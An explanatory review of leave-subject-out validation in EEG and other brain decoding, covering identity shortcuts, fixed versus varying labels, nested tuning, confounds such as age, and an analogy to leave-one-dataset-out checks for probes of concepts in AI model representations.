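# Leave-subject-out validation in brain decoding, and what it offers for testing whether AI representations encode content or the source of the data

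## How a brain decoder can succeed by recognising the person

Leave-subject-out validation tests a predictive model on people whose data was not used to train it. Researchers use it on brain recordings and other medical data because a recording carries information about whose brain it is as well as what that brain is doing, and a model can score highly by recognising the person alone. A related check, erasure, alters a model's internal representation until a simple classifier can no longer tell the people apart, then measures what the representation still predicts. Similarly, a representation in a large AI model that seems to carry a concept such as truth or deception may carry only traces of the dataset each example came from.

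### Decoding a brain recording

Brain decoding uses a recording of a person's brain activity to predict what they perceive, do or feel, or what illness they have. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) defines a decoder as a model that infers an external variable, typically the experimental condition or the person's health status, from brain images. The recording is often an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the voltage at electrodes on the scalp, or a series of magnetic resonance images (MRI).

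Most studies have few people and many data points. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists public EEG datasets, including a much-used one on imagined movement with 9 people, one on emotion with 15 and one on epileptic seizures with 23. To get enough examples from so few people, researchers cut each recording into short windows. One public depression dataset yields 8,267 two-second windows from 63 people. A program computes features for each window, for example the signal strength in each frequency band at each electrode, and a classifier learns to map the features to a label such as "depressed" or "healthy".

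The researcher then needs to know how well the classifier does on data it has not seen. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that a program that stored its training images and looked up their labels would make no errors on those images. So researchers set some data aside as a test set and train on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different portions set aside until they have tested on every portion.

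The difficulty lies in how the researcher chooses the test data. In a record-wise split, the researcher pools all the windows and divides them at random, so the same person appears in both training and test data. In leave-subject-out validation, the researcher holds out all the windows from one person or one group at a time and trains on the rest. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 30 people and 20 EEG-like windows each, which gives 600 rows of data but only 30 independent units. A random ten-fold split tests on 60 windows at a time, usually drawn from all the people. Leaving out one person tests on that person's 20 windows, with everything fitted on the other 29 people.

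Neither split is wrong in itself, since each imitates a different future use. Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025), in *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, set out four questions that a researcher might put to the same kind of data:

- How well does the model predict new windows from the same person?
- How well does it do on the same person in a new session, say on another day?
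- How well does it do on new people at the same medical centre?
- How well does it do on new people at a different centre?

A record-wise split answers the first question. Leave-subject-out validation answers the third, and data from a single centre cannot answer the fourth without strong assumptions. A device that tunes itself to its owner needs answers only to the first two. A diagnostic test needs an answer to at least the third, because it will be used on people whose data were not used to train the model. Some studies wrongly claim to answer the third question using a split that answers only the first.

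### Four people and their walking speeds

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with an example that can be worked by hand, and also measure the effect in phone-sensor data, a simulation and the published literature. In the example, the task is to diagnose four people, two healthy and two with Parkinson's disease, from their walking speed. The healthy people walk at constant speeds of 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person supplies ten records.

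Under a record-wise split, when the classifier is tested on the first record from the fast healthy person, its training data includes that person's other nine records, all at 1.0 and all labelled healthy. The slow healthy person is just as easy to classify, since no patient walks at 0.4. Every test record matches training records from the same person, so accuracy is 100%.

Leave-subject-out validation takes the twins away. Suppose the classifier looks for the cut-off speed that best separates the three remaining people, and calls anyone slower a patient:

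| Person left out | Speeds in training (m/s) | Cut-off falls between | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 1.0 | healthy 0.4; patients 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | healthy, right |
| Healthy, 0.4 | healthy 1.0; patients 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 and 1.0 | patient, wrong |
| Patient, 0.6 | healthy 1.0, 0.4; patient 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | healthy, wrong |
| Patient, 0.2 | healthy 1.0, 0.4; patient 0.6 | 0.6 and 1.0 | patient, right |

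Two out of four is the "roughly 50%" that Saeb and colleagues give, and it is what a coin would score. (In the first and last rows, a cut-off that puts everyone in one class fits the training data equally well, hence "roughly".)

The two percentages depend on different classifiers. A single cut-off cannot get more than three of these four people right, however the records are split, so reaching 100% requires a more flexible classifier. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training record, reaches 100% on the record-wise split. When whole people are left out, it scores zero, because each person's nearest neighbour in speed belongs to the other group. Flexible classifiers gain most from having the same people in the training and test sets, and modern neural networks are very flexible.

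The model in the record-wise test used an identity shortcut, meaning that it predicted the label by recognising the source of an example instead of using its content. Here the source is the person and the content is the disease, to the extent that it shows in how someone walks.

### How recognisable a brain is

EEG is a much better signature of a person than walking speed. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) used recordings of 15 people from four sessions over 199 days and measured the sources of variance in 630 frequency-based features. Differences between people accounted for 70.2% of the variance and differences between sessions for 2.4%. A classifier trained to identify the person from the first day's recordings still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the last day's, where guessing gives 0.067. (Balanced accuracy is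 the mean of the accuracies on each class, so a common class does not dominate.) Some of the signature may not be neural. Ugail and colleagues discarded no windows, even noisy ones, and they acknowledge that features of the recording itself may contribute.

They then trained a classifier on the 63-person depression dataset only to name people, with no access to any diagnosis, and looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it named. This separated patients from healthy controls perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A model can therefore score perfectly when the same people appear in the training and test data, even if it contains no information about depression. Classifiers trained on the diagnosis itself did well on people they had never seen, so this result doesn't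 show that the recordings hold no sign of depression.

Brookshire and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, cite reports of the same confounding outside EEG, in structural and functional MRI, retinal scans, voice recordings and data from smartphone motion sensors.

### Fixed and varying labels

Recognising the person was enough to get the diagnosis right because a diagnosis is a fixed label, the same for every window of data from one source. Other labels vary within a source. For example, a volunteer rests for three minutes and then does mental arithmetic for one, or imagines moving first the hands and then the feet. Li and colleagues class Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and depression as EEG tasks with fixed labels, and emotion, imagined movement and seizure prediction as tasks with varying labels.

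Suppose a classifier identifies the person *s* without error and has no other information. The best it can do is guess that person's most common class. If every person contributes the same number of windows, its accuracy is the average, over people, of max P(class | *s*). When each person's label is fixed, this probability is 1 for everyone, so identity alone gives a perfect score. The probability drops to 0.5 for someone who spends half the session in each of two states, and knowing who they are is then no better than guessing at random.

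In *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues compare the problem to classifying paintings, where the painter stands for the person and what the picture shows stands for the label. If every Van Gogh in the collection shows a cat and every Picasso a dog, a classifier can sort cats from dogs by brushwork, but it will fail on a third painter's work. If both men painted both animals, the classifier has to recognise the animal, because brushwork no longer separates cats from dogs.

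Carlson and colleagues ran the comparison on one set of animals. They had recordings from electrodes in 11 brain regions of 26 mice, 14 of them ordinary and 12 with a mutation that serves as a model of bipolar disorder. Each mouse spent time in its home cage and in two stressful situations. A small neural network predicted three labels from one-second windows: whether the mouse was under stress, which varies within a mouse; its genotype, which is fixed; and a label that the researchers assigned to each mouse at random. The scores are AUROCs:

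| Label | Random split of windows | Whole mice left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stress (varying) | 0.932 | 0.886 |
| Genotype (fixed) | 0.980 | 0.639 |
| Random label per mouse (fixed) | 0.979 | 0.579 |

The random label in the last row has no content to decode, so its score of 0.979 comes entirely from recognising mice. The same network identified the right mouse out of 26 for 95% of windows. The 0.980 for genotype is therefore not evidence that the network found a signature of the mutation. On unseen mice, the genotype score stayed above 0.5. However, the study's 58,135 windows came from only 26 mice, and the score varied so much from one group of held-out mice to the next (a standard deviation of 0.118) that it is hard to distinguish from the random label's score.

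Stress decoding lost far less accuracy, but it still lost some. Having the same animals in the training and test data helps even when the label varies within each animal, because a network trained on one mouse's calm and stressed windows has already learned how stress looks in that mouse. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift between people in how a state shows up in the signal. The shift makes the model less accurate on new subjects, but the model is still detecting the state rather than recognising the individual.

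Some labels fall between the two types. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) uses a chronic stress dataset in which each recording has its own questionnaire score, so a person's label could change between recordings. But 14 of the 17 people fell on the same side of the threshold every time. Determining whether a label is fixed therefore requires counting how often it changes in the data, because its definition is not enough to tell.

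Leaving out whole people stops a model from scoring well by recognising a person and recalling their label, because it has never seen the people it is tested on. Wang and colleagues note that the model can still learn this shortcut during training, and that the test only stops the shortcut from improving the score. Some personal traits also carry over to new people. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, Max Little imagines a study whose healthy volunteers all happen to be younger than its patients. A classifier that detects age will do well on held-out people from that study, and the careful split may make readers trust the result more. Lin and colleagues see three possible explanations for a good leave-subject-out score: the model found a real marker of the condition, stable personal traits that happen to go with the condition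 in this group, or a mixture of the two.

### From people to datasets

The model that Lin and colleagues examined was no longer a classifier built for one task. A foundation model is a large model that its developers pretrain on broad data and others then reuse for many purposes; language models are the best-known kind, and there are now foundation models for EEG, brain scans and tissue slides. To find out what such a model has picked up, a researcher feeds it an input, leaves its weights unchanged and records the vector of numbers at some layer. That vector is a frozen representation. The researcher then trains a probe on it, a simple classifier of roughly this form:

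prediction = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the frozen representation, *W* and *b* are the probe's weights, and *g* turns the result into class probabilities. With a language model, *h* might come from a sentence and the label might be "true" or "false". *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) states the usual premise that the concept exists in the model's activations as a direction one can read off.

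In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that an accurate probe shows only that a property is decodable. The model may never use that property. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

A common safeguard is a control task, which means training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones. This catches a probe powerful enough to fit anything, but it can miss an identity shortcut. If the random labels change from example to example, they no longer follow the source. A probe that uses only the source will then do badly on them and well on the real labels, so it will appear selective. Giving each mouse one random label is the stricter control, because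 it keeps the tie between source and label and destroys only the content.

A model can use this shortcut only if it can identify the source from the data, and with datasets it often can. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained neural networks to tell which of several large image collections a picture came from. On three collections the networks were 84.7% accurate, compared with 45.4% for human experts and 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of this accuracy to differences in the collections' original resolutions. Shrinking every picture to a common size leaves faint marks that a network can detect, even on computer-generated patterns with no recognisable content. When they grouped the pictures by what they show, the collections became nearly indistinguishable.

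A model's representations can also contain information about which hospital the data came from. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from a foundation model's representations of stomach-tissue slides with an accuracy of 0.910, compared with 0.52 for always guessing the most common hospital. Checking for this is simple enough that *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses prediction of the medical centre as a control task for such models in general.

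So the pieces of the brain-decoding problem have counterparts:

| Brain decoding | Representations in AI models |
|---|---|
| Person | Dataset, hospital or prompt collection |
| Window | Example: an image, a statement, a prompt |
| Diagnosis | Concept: truth, deception, harmful intent |
| Fixed label | Dataset whose examples all share one class |
| Varying label | Dataset that contains both classes |
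| Leave-subject-out validation | Leave-one-source-out validation |

The third row is the cognitive content that a representation is supposed to carry, such as a person's mental or clinical state or, in a language model, a concept. If all the harmful prompts in a training set come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, the label is fixed within each collection, just as a diagnosis is fixed within each person. The practice in the last row is already routine in some brain imaging. Varoquaux, in his part of the exchange with Little, describes a study that left out whole scanning sites to learn whether signs of a disorder would carry over from one site to another.

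Leave-subject-out results are harder to interpret when the thing held out is a dataset instead of a person. Thirty volunteers in one study are roughly thirty draws from one population, and ideally the same clinicians applied the same criteria to all of them. Someone testing a probe for deception may have five datasets, built for different purposes by people who never agreed on what counts as deception. The probe can then fail on the fifth because the concept has changed, even if it didn't learn a shortcut. It can also pass by using a shortcut, if the fifth dataset was built from the same template as the other four and still contains the superficial features the probe relied on.

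## What a leave-subject-out score estimates: theory and simulation

### The procedure

To run leave-subject-out validation, a researcher:

1. marks every window with the person it came from, and divides the people into portions called folds, keeping all of one person's windows together;
2. sets one fold aside for testing;
3. uses only the remaining people to fit everything that depends on data, including the averages for scaling, the choice of features, the classifier's settings and the classifier itself;
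4. applies all of this unchanged to the test fold and counts the errors;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 for each fold and averages the results.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. *Model validation in machine learning* illustrates this with invented results for 60 random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. A researcher who picks the features that best match all 60 labels and then cross-validates gets an accuracy of 93.3%. Picking the features separately within each training set lowers the accuracy to 51.7%. With so many features, some will match the labels by chance, and a researcher who picks them before cross-validating has used the test labels to choose them.

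Step 5 also requires choosing whether to weight windows or people equally. Pooling all the windows gives a person with 500 windows ten times the weight of a person with 50. Averaging within each person first gives everyone the same weight, which suits a claim about how well the classifier will do on a new person.

A test fold can hold one person or several. Leaving out one person at a time keeps the training set as large as possible, but if each person has a single fixed label, the test fold contains only one class and its AUROC can't be computed. The training set is also slightly unbalanced. In a study of 15 patients and 15 healthy people, leaving out a patient leaves 14 patients and 15 healthy people for training. A classifier that has learned nothing and predicts the more common class in its training set will therefore get every test person wrong, and score 0% instead of 50%. In his part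 of Little and colleagues' paper, Varoquaux advises against leaving out single cases and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, redrawn many times.

### Nested tuning

Neural networks overfit small datasets easily, so researchers usually stop training when the error on some monitoring data stops falling. Some EEG studies monitor the error on the same people they later report results for, which lets the test data influence the model. Nested validation prevents this by splitting the training people again. Researchers fit the model on data from some of them, use data from the others to decide when to stop, and leave the test data out until the end. The inner split must also keep each person's windows together, or the tuning may favour settings that help the model recognise people.

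Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 networks to measure the difference. They used four network designs on three tasks: distinguishing Parkinson's patients from healthy people (81 people), distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people (88), and distinguishing four real or imagined fist movements (106). The table gives the median balanced accuracy across people for the smallest network, ShallowConvNet, and a larger one, DeepConvNet, with one person left out at a time. The nested figures are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

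| Task | Network | Not nested | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's (chance 50%) | ShallowConvNet | 99.4% | 88.4% |
| | DeepConvNet | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Alzheimer's (chance 33%) | ShallowConvNet | 88.2% | 63.0% |
| | DeepConvNet | 90.6% | 52.4% |
| Fist movement (chance 25%) | ShallowConvNet | 59.0% | 53.6% |
| | DeepConvNet | 58.9% | 52.4% |

The larger network looks better on both diagnoses without nesting, but the smaller one does better with it. Every test in the table left out whole people, so a study can do this and still overstate accuracy by more than 30 points.

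The scores for fist movements were affected much less, probably because the label varies within each person. A diagnosis is the same for all of a test person's windows, so a network biased towards the correct class gets nearly all of them right. The network is likely to have that bias at some point in training, and stopping there produces a near-perfect score. A bias towards one of four fist movements helps with only about a quarter of the windows.

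Full nesting requires 20 × 19 = 380 training runs for 20 people. Del Pup and colleagues suggest it for studies of up to 20 people. For up to 50, they suggest holding out one test person at a time with ten inner folds, and for larger studies, ten outer folds with ten inner folds. Researchers also have to report all the inner splits, because by picking the highest-scoring one for each test person, the team could have claimed medians of 100%, 99% and 64% for DeepConvNet on the three tasks.

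### Error on known people and on new people

Let *T* be the training data, *f* the classifier trained on it, and *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) the loss on a record with features *x* and label *y*, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The two kinds of split estimate different averages of this loss:

Error(known) = E[*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*))], where (*x*, *y*) is a new record from a person in *T*

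Error(new) = E[*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*))], where (*x*, *y*) is a record from a person drawn from the population *P* and absent from *T*

Both averages also run over the training sets the researcher might have collected. A record-wise split estimates Error(known) and leave-subject-out validation estimates Error(new), each for a training set slightly smaller than the full one.

Which split is right depends on how the model will be used. Cross-validation is right on average if the joint distribution of each held-out record and its training data is the same as it will be for future records and theirs. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) derived this condition for squared-error loss, and *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) showed that it is sufficient for any loss. Bias comes from a correlation between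 test and training records that will be missing when the model is in use, not from correlation within the training data itself.

For squared error, they also give the size of the resulting bias:

Error in use − cross-validated error = 2 × [Cov(prediction, outcome) in cross-validation − Cov(prediction, outcome) in use]

If predictions follow outcomes more closely when the training and test data share a person than they will on new people, the bracket is positive and the cross-validated error is too low. Yuval and Rosset estimate this term and add it as a correction. Their derivation assumes that a person shifts the outcome but that the features are drawn independently. In brain recordings the person also shifts the features, so their correction doesn't apply directly, though the condition for a positive bracket still does.

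### A label with no effect on the data

Saeb and colleagues simulated the problem with an additive model. Apart from a small term common to everyone, each feature of each record is

feature = *a* × label + *b* × personal offset + *c* × noise

The label is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The simulation draws the personal offset once per person and feature, and draws new noise for every record. Both come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

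Suppose *a* = 0, so the disease leaves no trace at all, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.5. There are ten features and 30 people, half of them labelled as patients, with 20 windows each. The expected squared distance between two windows is

- 10 × 2*c*² = 5 if they come from the same person, and
- 10 × 2(*b*² + *c*²) = 85 if they come from different people.

Under a record-wise split, the nearest training window therefore almost always comes from the same person as the test window. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies that person's label and scores close to 100%. If all of that person's data is left out of training, the nearest window comes from one of 29 other people, 14 of whom share the test person's label. Since the features are unrelated to the label, the expected accuracy is 14/29, or 48%. If the label varied evenly within each person, the record-wise score would also be near chance.

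Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, ran a simulation of this kind with 20 people, no disease effect and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), and the record-wise AUROC was 0.89. The shortcut also appeared in a version where everyone had the same average but each person's successive records resembled one another. The AUROC there was 0.80 record-wise and 0.57 on new people. Among the paper's six simulations, the shortcut disappeared only when every record of every person was drawn independently from the same distribution.

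A real disease effect does not remove the gap. With *a* = 0.5, a classifier that knew the model exactly would be right about a window from a new person with probability

Φ(*a*√10 / √(*b*² + *c*²)) = Φ(0.77) = 78%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging any number of windows from that person removes the noise but leaves the personal offset, and raises the figure only to 79%. A record-wise test of the same data would still give nearly 100%.

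Saeb and colleagues ran their simulation with *a* = 0.5 and many values of *b* and *c*, and compared the error from each split with the true error on ten new simulated people. The leave-subject-out error stayed close to the true error, but the record-wise error was far too low. The gap was largest with few people and shrank as the number of people grew, because each person is harder to recognise in a larger group.

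*Model validation in machine learning* gives figures for its example of 30 people with 20 windows each and 64 features per window. The counts were invented for teaching and don't come from a simulation. Ten-fold validation on windows gives 97.0% accuracy, or 18 errors in 600. Leaving out one person at a time gives 71.0%, or 174 errors. Accuracy for individual people ranges from 50% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points.

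That spread is narrower than it would be with real people. If the classifier had the same 71% chance of being right on every window from every person, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10.1 points across sets of 20 windows. So the simulated people hardly differ in how easy they are to classify. Real people differ a great deal. In the nested tests by Del Pup and colleagues, accuracy was close to zero for some patients and some healthy people, which means the network was consistently wrong about them.

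### The dispute between Saeb and Little

Saeb and colleagues concluded that studies meant for diagnosing new patients should split data by person. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those with record-wise splits and 13.0% for the others. The papers addressed different problems, so the difference in error cannot be attributed entirely to the split. Both groups had been cited about equally often, with medians of 9 and 10.5 citations.

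Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, and his colleagues objected that splitting by person can be invalid. Cross-validation theory assumes that training and test data have the same distribution. If each person's records form a separate cluster and are independent within it, splitting the records at random satisfies this assumption, but splitting by person does not. They supported this with voice recordings from Parkinson's patients. On one feature, every held-out person's distribution differed significantly from that of the rest, yet successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

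This defence of record-wise splits is sound if future records will come from the same clusters, meaning the same people, but a diagnostic test will be used on new people. Each person's cluster is then itself a random draw, and records that share it are dependent even if they show no correlation over time. Saeb and colleagues replied that with a small enough group, a record-wise test would let a researcher "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

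Little's second objection was underfitting. If an important part of the pattern shows up in only one person, leaving that person out stops the classifier from learning it, which raises the error for a reason unrelated to recognising people. The phone-sensor data in the original paper fit this explanation well. Thirty people each did the same six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, so knowing who someone was could not reveal what they were doing. On new people, the error was 27% for a classifier trained on one person and about 7% for one trained on 29. The record-wise error was about 2% throughout. The gap between the record-wise error and the error on new people therefore reflects how differently people move, and the evidence for an identity shortcut comes from the simulation.

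Even with underfitting, the leave-subject-out score is a good guide to how the present classifier will do on new people. Someone who buys a device trained on one other person will see errors of around 27%. But the score is a poor predictor of what a larger study could achieve. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) examined whether underfitting explains the gap between the two splits, using phone data on Parkinson's disease and a test that shuffles the labels between people. They found some underfitting, argued that more participants would reduce it, and concluded that it could not explain the gap on its own.

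The two sides agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Little pointed out that changing the split does not change the confound itself, and Varoquaux agreed that the split can measure a confound's impact but cannot fix the confound. Saeb and colleagues conceded that even splitting by person may not be strict enough, because developers who try many versions of a model on the same held-out people adapt the model to those people.

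Everyone also accepted that some uses call for testing on people the model has trained on. A brain–computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a device, may be calibrated to its owner before use. Leaving the owner out of training would measure how well the device works before calibration, but the owner wants to know how well it will work afterward. The right test trains on the owner's earlier sessions and tests on later ones. A random record-wise split is still wrong here, as Saeb and colleagues note, because it lets the model train on data recorded after the test data. It can also put windows recorded seconds apart on opposite sides of the split.

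### Why the number of people sets the uncertainty

Windows from one person tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra window adds less information than an extra person would. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations is

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of windows, *m* the number per person and *ρ* the correlation between two windows from the same person. With 600 windows from 30 people and *ρ* = 0.6, the effective number is 48. Cutting the recordings into 60,000 windows raises it only to 50 if *ρ* stays the same. However finely the researcher cuts, the result cannot exceed the number of people divided by *ρ*.

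If the classifier gets either all or none of each person's windows right, *ρ* is 1 and the effective number is 30. An accuracy of 71% then has a 95% confidence interval of about ±16 points. Treating the 600 windows as independent would give ±4 points.

The spread between folds is an unreliable measure of the score's uncertainty, because the folds share most of their training data. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites work showing that simple variance formulas are too optimistic for this reason, and Del Pup and colleagues left out significance tests. One alternative is to resample people with replacement many times, keeping each person's data together, and see how much the score varies when it is recalculated each time.

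*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compares record-wise and person-wise splits on voice recordings in Parkinson's disease. The pooled AUROC was 0.892 with the record-wise split and 0.693 with the person-wise split. Resampling people gave a 95% interval of 0.087 to 0.330 for the difference. A calculation from the fold scores, corrected for their overlap, gave −0.021 to 0.371, which just includes zero. Some test folds contained only one or two healthy people, which made their scores unstable.

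### Refitting without one person

A result can also depend heavily on one person in the training data, and a leave-subject-out score does not necessarily show this. A drop-one refit shows it by removing one person from the study, refitting the model on the others, and checking how much the results for everyone else change.

Suppose three healthy people have values of 0, 1 and 2 on some feature, and three patients have 4, 5 and 15. The classifier puts its cut-off midway between the two group averages. Leaving out each person in turn gives four right answers out of six, with the patients at 4 and 5 both classed as healthy. The patient at 15 causes both errors by pulling the patients' average, and with it the cut-off, too high. But this patient is classified correctly, so their own result doesn't reveal the problem. If they are removed from the data, the same procedure gets all five of the others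 right.

Del Pup and colleagues came close to running this check on real data. Their fully nested design tested many networks on each person, with training sets that differed only in which other person was held out for monitoring. For fist movements, accuracy on a given test person typically varied by 20 to 30 points between networks. For the two diagnoses, it sometimes ranged from 0% to 100%. The held-out person also determined when training stopped, so this variation reflects both the loss of one person from the training set and the change in stopping point. A single run per test person would not have shown it.

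### Passing for the wrong reason

A classifier can pass every check so far without detecting the disease. In Little's example, the patients are older than the healthy volunteers. Suppose the patients average 70 years old and the volunteers 50, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each group. Suppose also that the EEG contains no sign of the disease but can be used to estimate a person's age, with an error that has a standard deviation of 5 years. A classifier that learns to label everyone with an estimated age over 60 as a patient will correctly classify Φ(10/√50) = 92% of new people from the same study.

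Nested tuning would not change the score, and dropping any one person would barely move the cut-off. Recruiting more people in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 92%. In a clinic where patients and healthy visitors are the same age, accuracy would fall to 50%.

In terms of the formula, the study has estimated Error(new) correctly for a population *P* in which patients are older than healthy people.

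The remedy is to break the link between trait and label, either in all the data or at least in the test set. In their 2017 analysis of the phone data, Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared only men and matched each patient with a healthy volunteer of the same age, because the healthy volunteers were younger overall. Otherwise, they explain, they could not have told whether the classifier was detecting the disease or the age group. Varoquaux describes a study that predicted age from brain scans. Because older people might move more in the scanner, the researchers tested the model on a subset of people in which age and movement were uncorrelated.

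Matching discards data and deals only with measured traits. A common alternative is to estimate how much of each feature the trait explains and subtract that part, but this can leak information about the label into the corrected features. *Confound-leakage* reports an attempt to identify people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from features of their speech. Subtracting the effects of age, sex, education and depression raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. The paper warns that leakage can produce such a rise.

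### When the units are a few datasets

In their reply to Little, Saeb and colleagues assumed that researchers recruit people at random from the target population. A handful of datasets or hospitals chosen because they are available is not a sample of any clear population. Error(new) is an average over draws from *P*, so it has no definite value without a *P*. The mean score over held-out datasets then describes only those datasets.

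Even if the datasets were a random sample, there would be too few of them. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an invented example of three hospitals with 200 examinations each. Accuracy is 93.0% when the hospitals are mixed, but 89%, 80% and 61% when each is held out in turn. The usual 95% interval for the mean of these three scores would run from 41% to 112%. The guide therefore recommends reporting each hospital's result separately and investigating why accuracy was so low at the third. More examinations from the same three hospitals would not help, because there would still be only three tests of how well the model works at a new hospital.

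Passing on every held-out dataset is also weak evidence when there are only a few. Suppose a model passes on five out of five. If the datasets were drawn at random, the true pass rate could be as low as 55%, because a model with that rate would still pass all five with a probability of 5% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Thirty passes out of thirty people would raise that limit to 90%. If the datasets were not drawn at random, even the 55% limit is unjustified.

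Little's point about underfitting also matters more here, because leaving out one dataset in five may remove the only examples of some form of the concept, whereas leaving out one person in thirty removes little of the variety in the training data. A drop-one refit helps show how much each dataset contributes. If removing one dataset ruins the results on all the others, the apparent generalisation came mainly from that dataset.

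## Experiments that score the same brain data with and without shared people

Simulations show how much an identity shortcut can raise a score. To measure how much it does in real recordings, researchers keep the dataset and model fixed and change only the split, from record-wise to leave-subject-out.

### Diagnoses that fail on new people

In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire and colleagues ran this comparison on Alzheimer's disease and on epileptic seizures. They reused two neural network designs, unchanged, from published studies that had split their data record-wise. The Alzheimer's data came from a memory clinic and covered 49 patients with dementia and 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no sign of even mild impairment. The researchers cut each person's five-minute recording, made at rest with eyes open, into two-second windows.

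With the record-wise split, accuracy was 99.8%. On new people it was 53.0%, with a 95% interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, so it may have been no better than chance. The patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group (73.9 against 63.9), so a network could have beaten chance on new people by estimating age, without detecting any dementia. This network did not clearly beat chance even with that age difference in the data.

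The seizure data included 47 seizures from 14 patients. The network had to distinguish 1.5-second windows recorded during a seizure from windows recorded outside one. Accuracy was 79.1% with the record-wise split and 65.1% on new patients. The label varies within each person, so this drop needs another explanation. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network learned what a seizure looks like in each particular patient. With the record-wise split, windows from a single seizure could also appear in both the training and test sets.

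They then checked 63 papers published since 2018 that used deep learning on EEG to identify a clinical condition. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. They classed another 39 as record-wise, 3 as using both splits and 4 as unclear. The 39 include studies that deliberately built a separate seizure detector for each patient, so not all of them are mistakes. Most of the team worked for SPARK Neuro, which develops diagnostic aids for dementia and paid for the study.

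A comparison from September 2026 found the same drop in two very different groups. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, used recordings of 121 children counting cartoon characters, 61 of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and of 149 adults at rest, 100 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Aggul reduced both datasets to the same 18 electrodes, computed the same 252 features for each two-second window and trained the same type of random forest. These are the balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

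| Condition | Record-wise split | New people |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |

Before computing the features, Aggul rescaled each electrode's signal to that person's average and spread. The random forest therefore could not recognise people by overall signal strength, yet the record-wise scores were still above 90%. Near-duplicates may explain some of this performance. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half, so many test windows shared a full second of raw signal with a training window.

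The Parkinson's result also shows why balanced accuracy matters. On new people, plain accuracy was 68% and balanced accuracy was 56.2%. Labeling everyone a patient would have given a plain accuracy of 67%.

The networks still had some ability to diagnose new people. Aggul trained four neural networks with whole people held out and averaged the predictions for each person's windows. The best network for ADHD reached a balanced accuracy of 73% (66% to 80% when resampling people), and the best for Parkinson's reached 64% (55% to 72%). Picking the best of four inflates these figures slightly. Aggul also warns that medication, other illnesses and details of the recording may account for part of the remaining accuracy.

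A record-wise split can mislead researchers about where the signal lies as well as how strong it is. In *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), leaving out whole people reversed which part of the scalp, the back or the front, was more informative about how easily someone can be hypnotised.

### Two causes of the drop

A lower score on new people can come from the identity shortcut or from differences in how a state shows up in each brain. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by running one neural network on tasks with fixed and varying labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the network's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last two rows use the same 50 people.

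| Task | People | Label | Shared people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, target or novel stimulus | 96 | varying | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| Imagined movement of fists or feet | 109 | varying | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or healthy | 88 | fixed | 97.7 | 47.9 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 149 | fixed | 98.6 | 60.2 |
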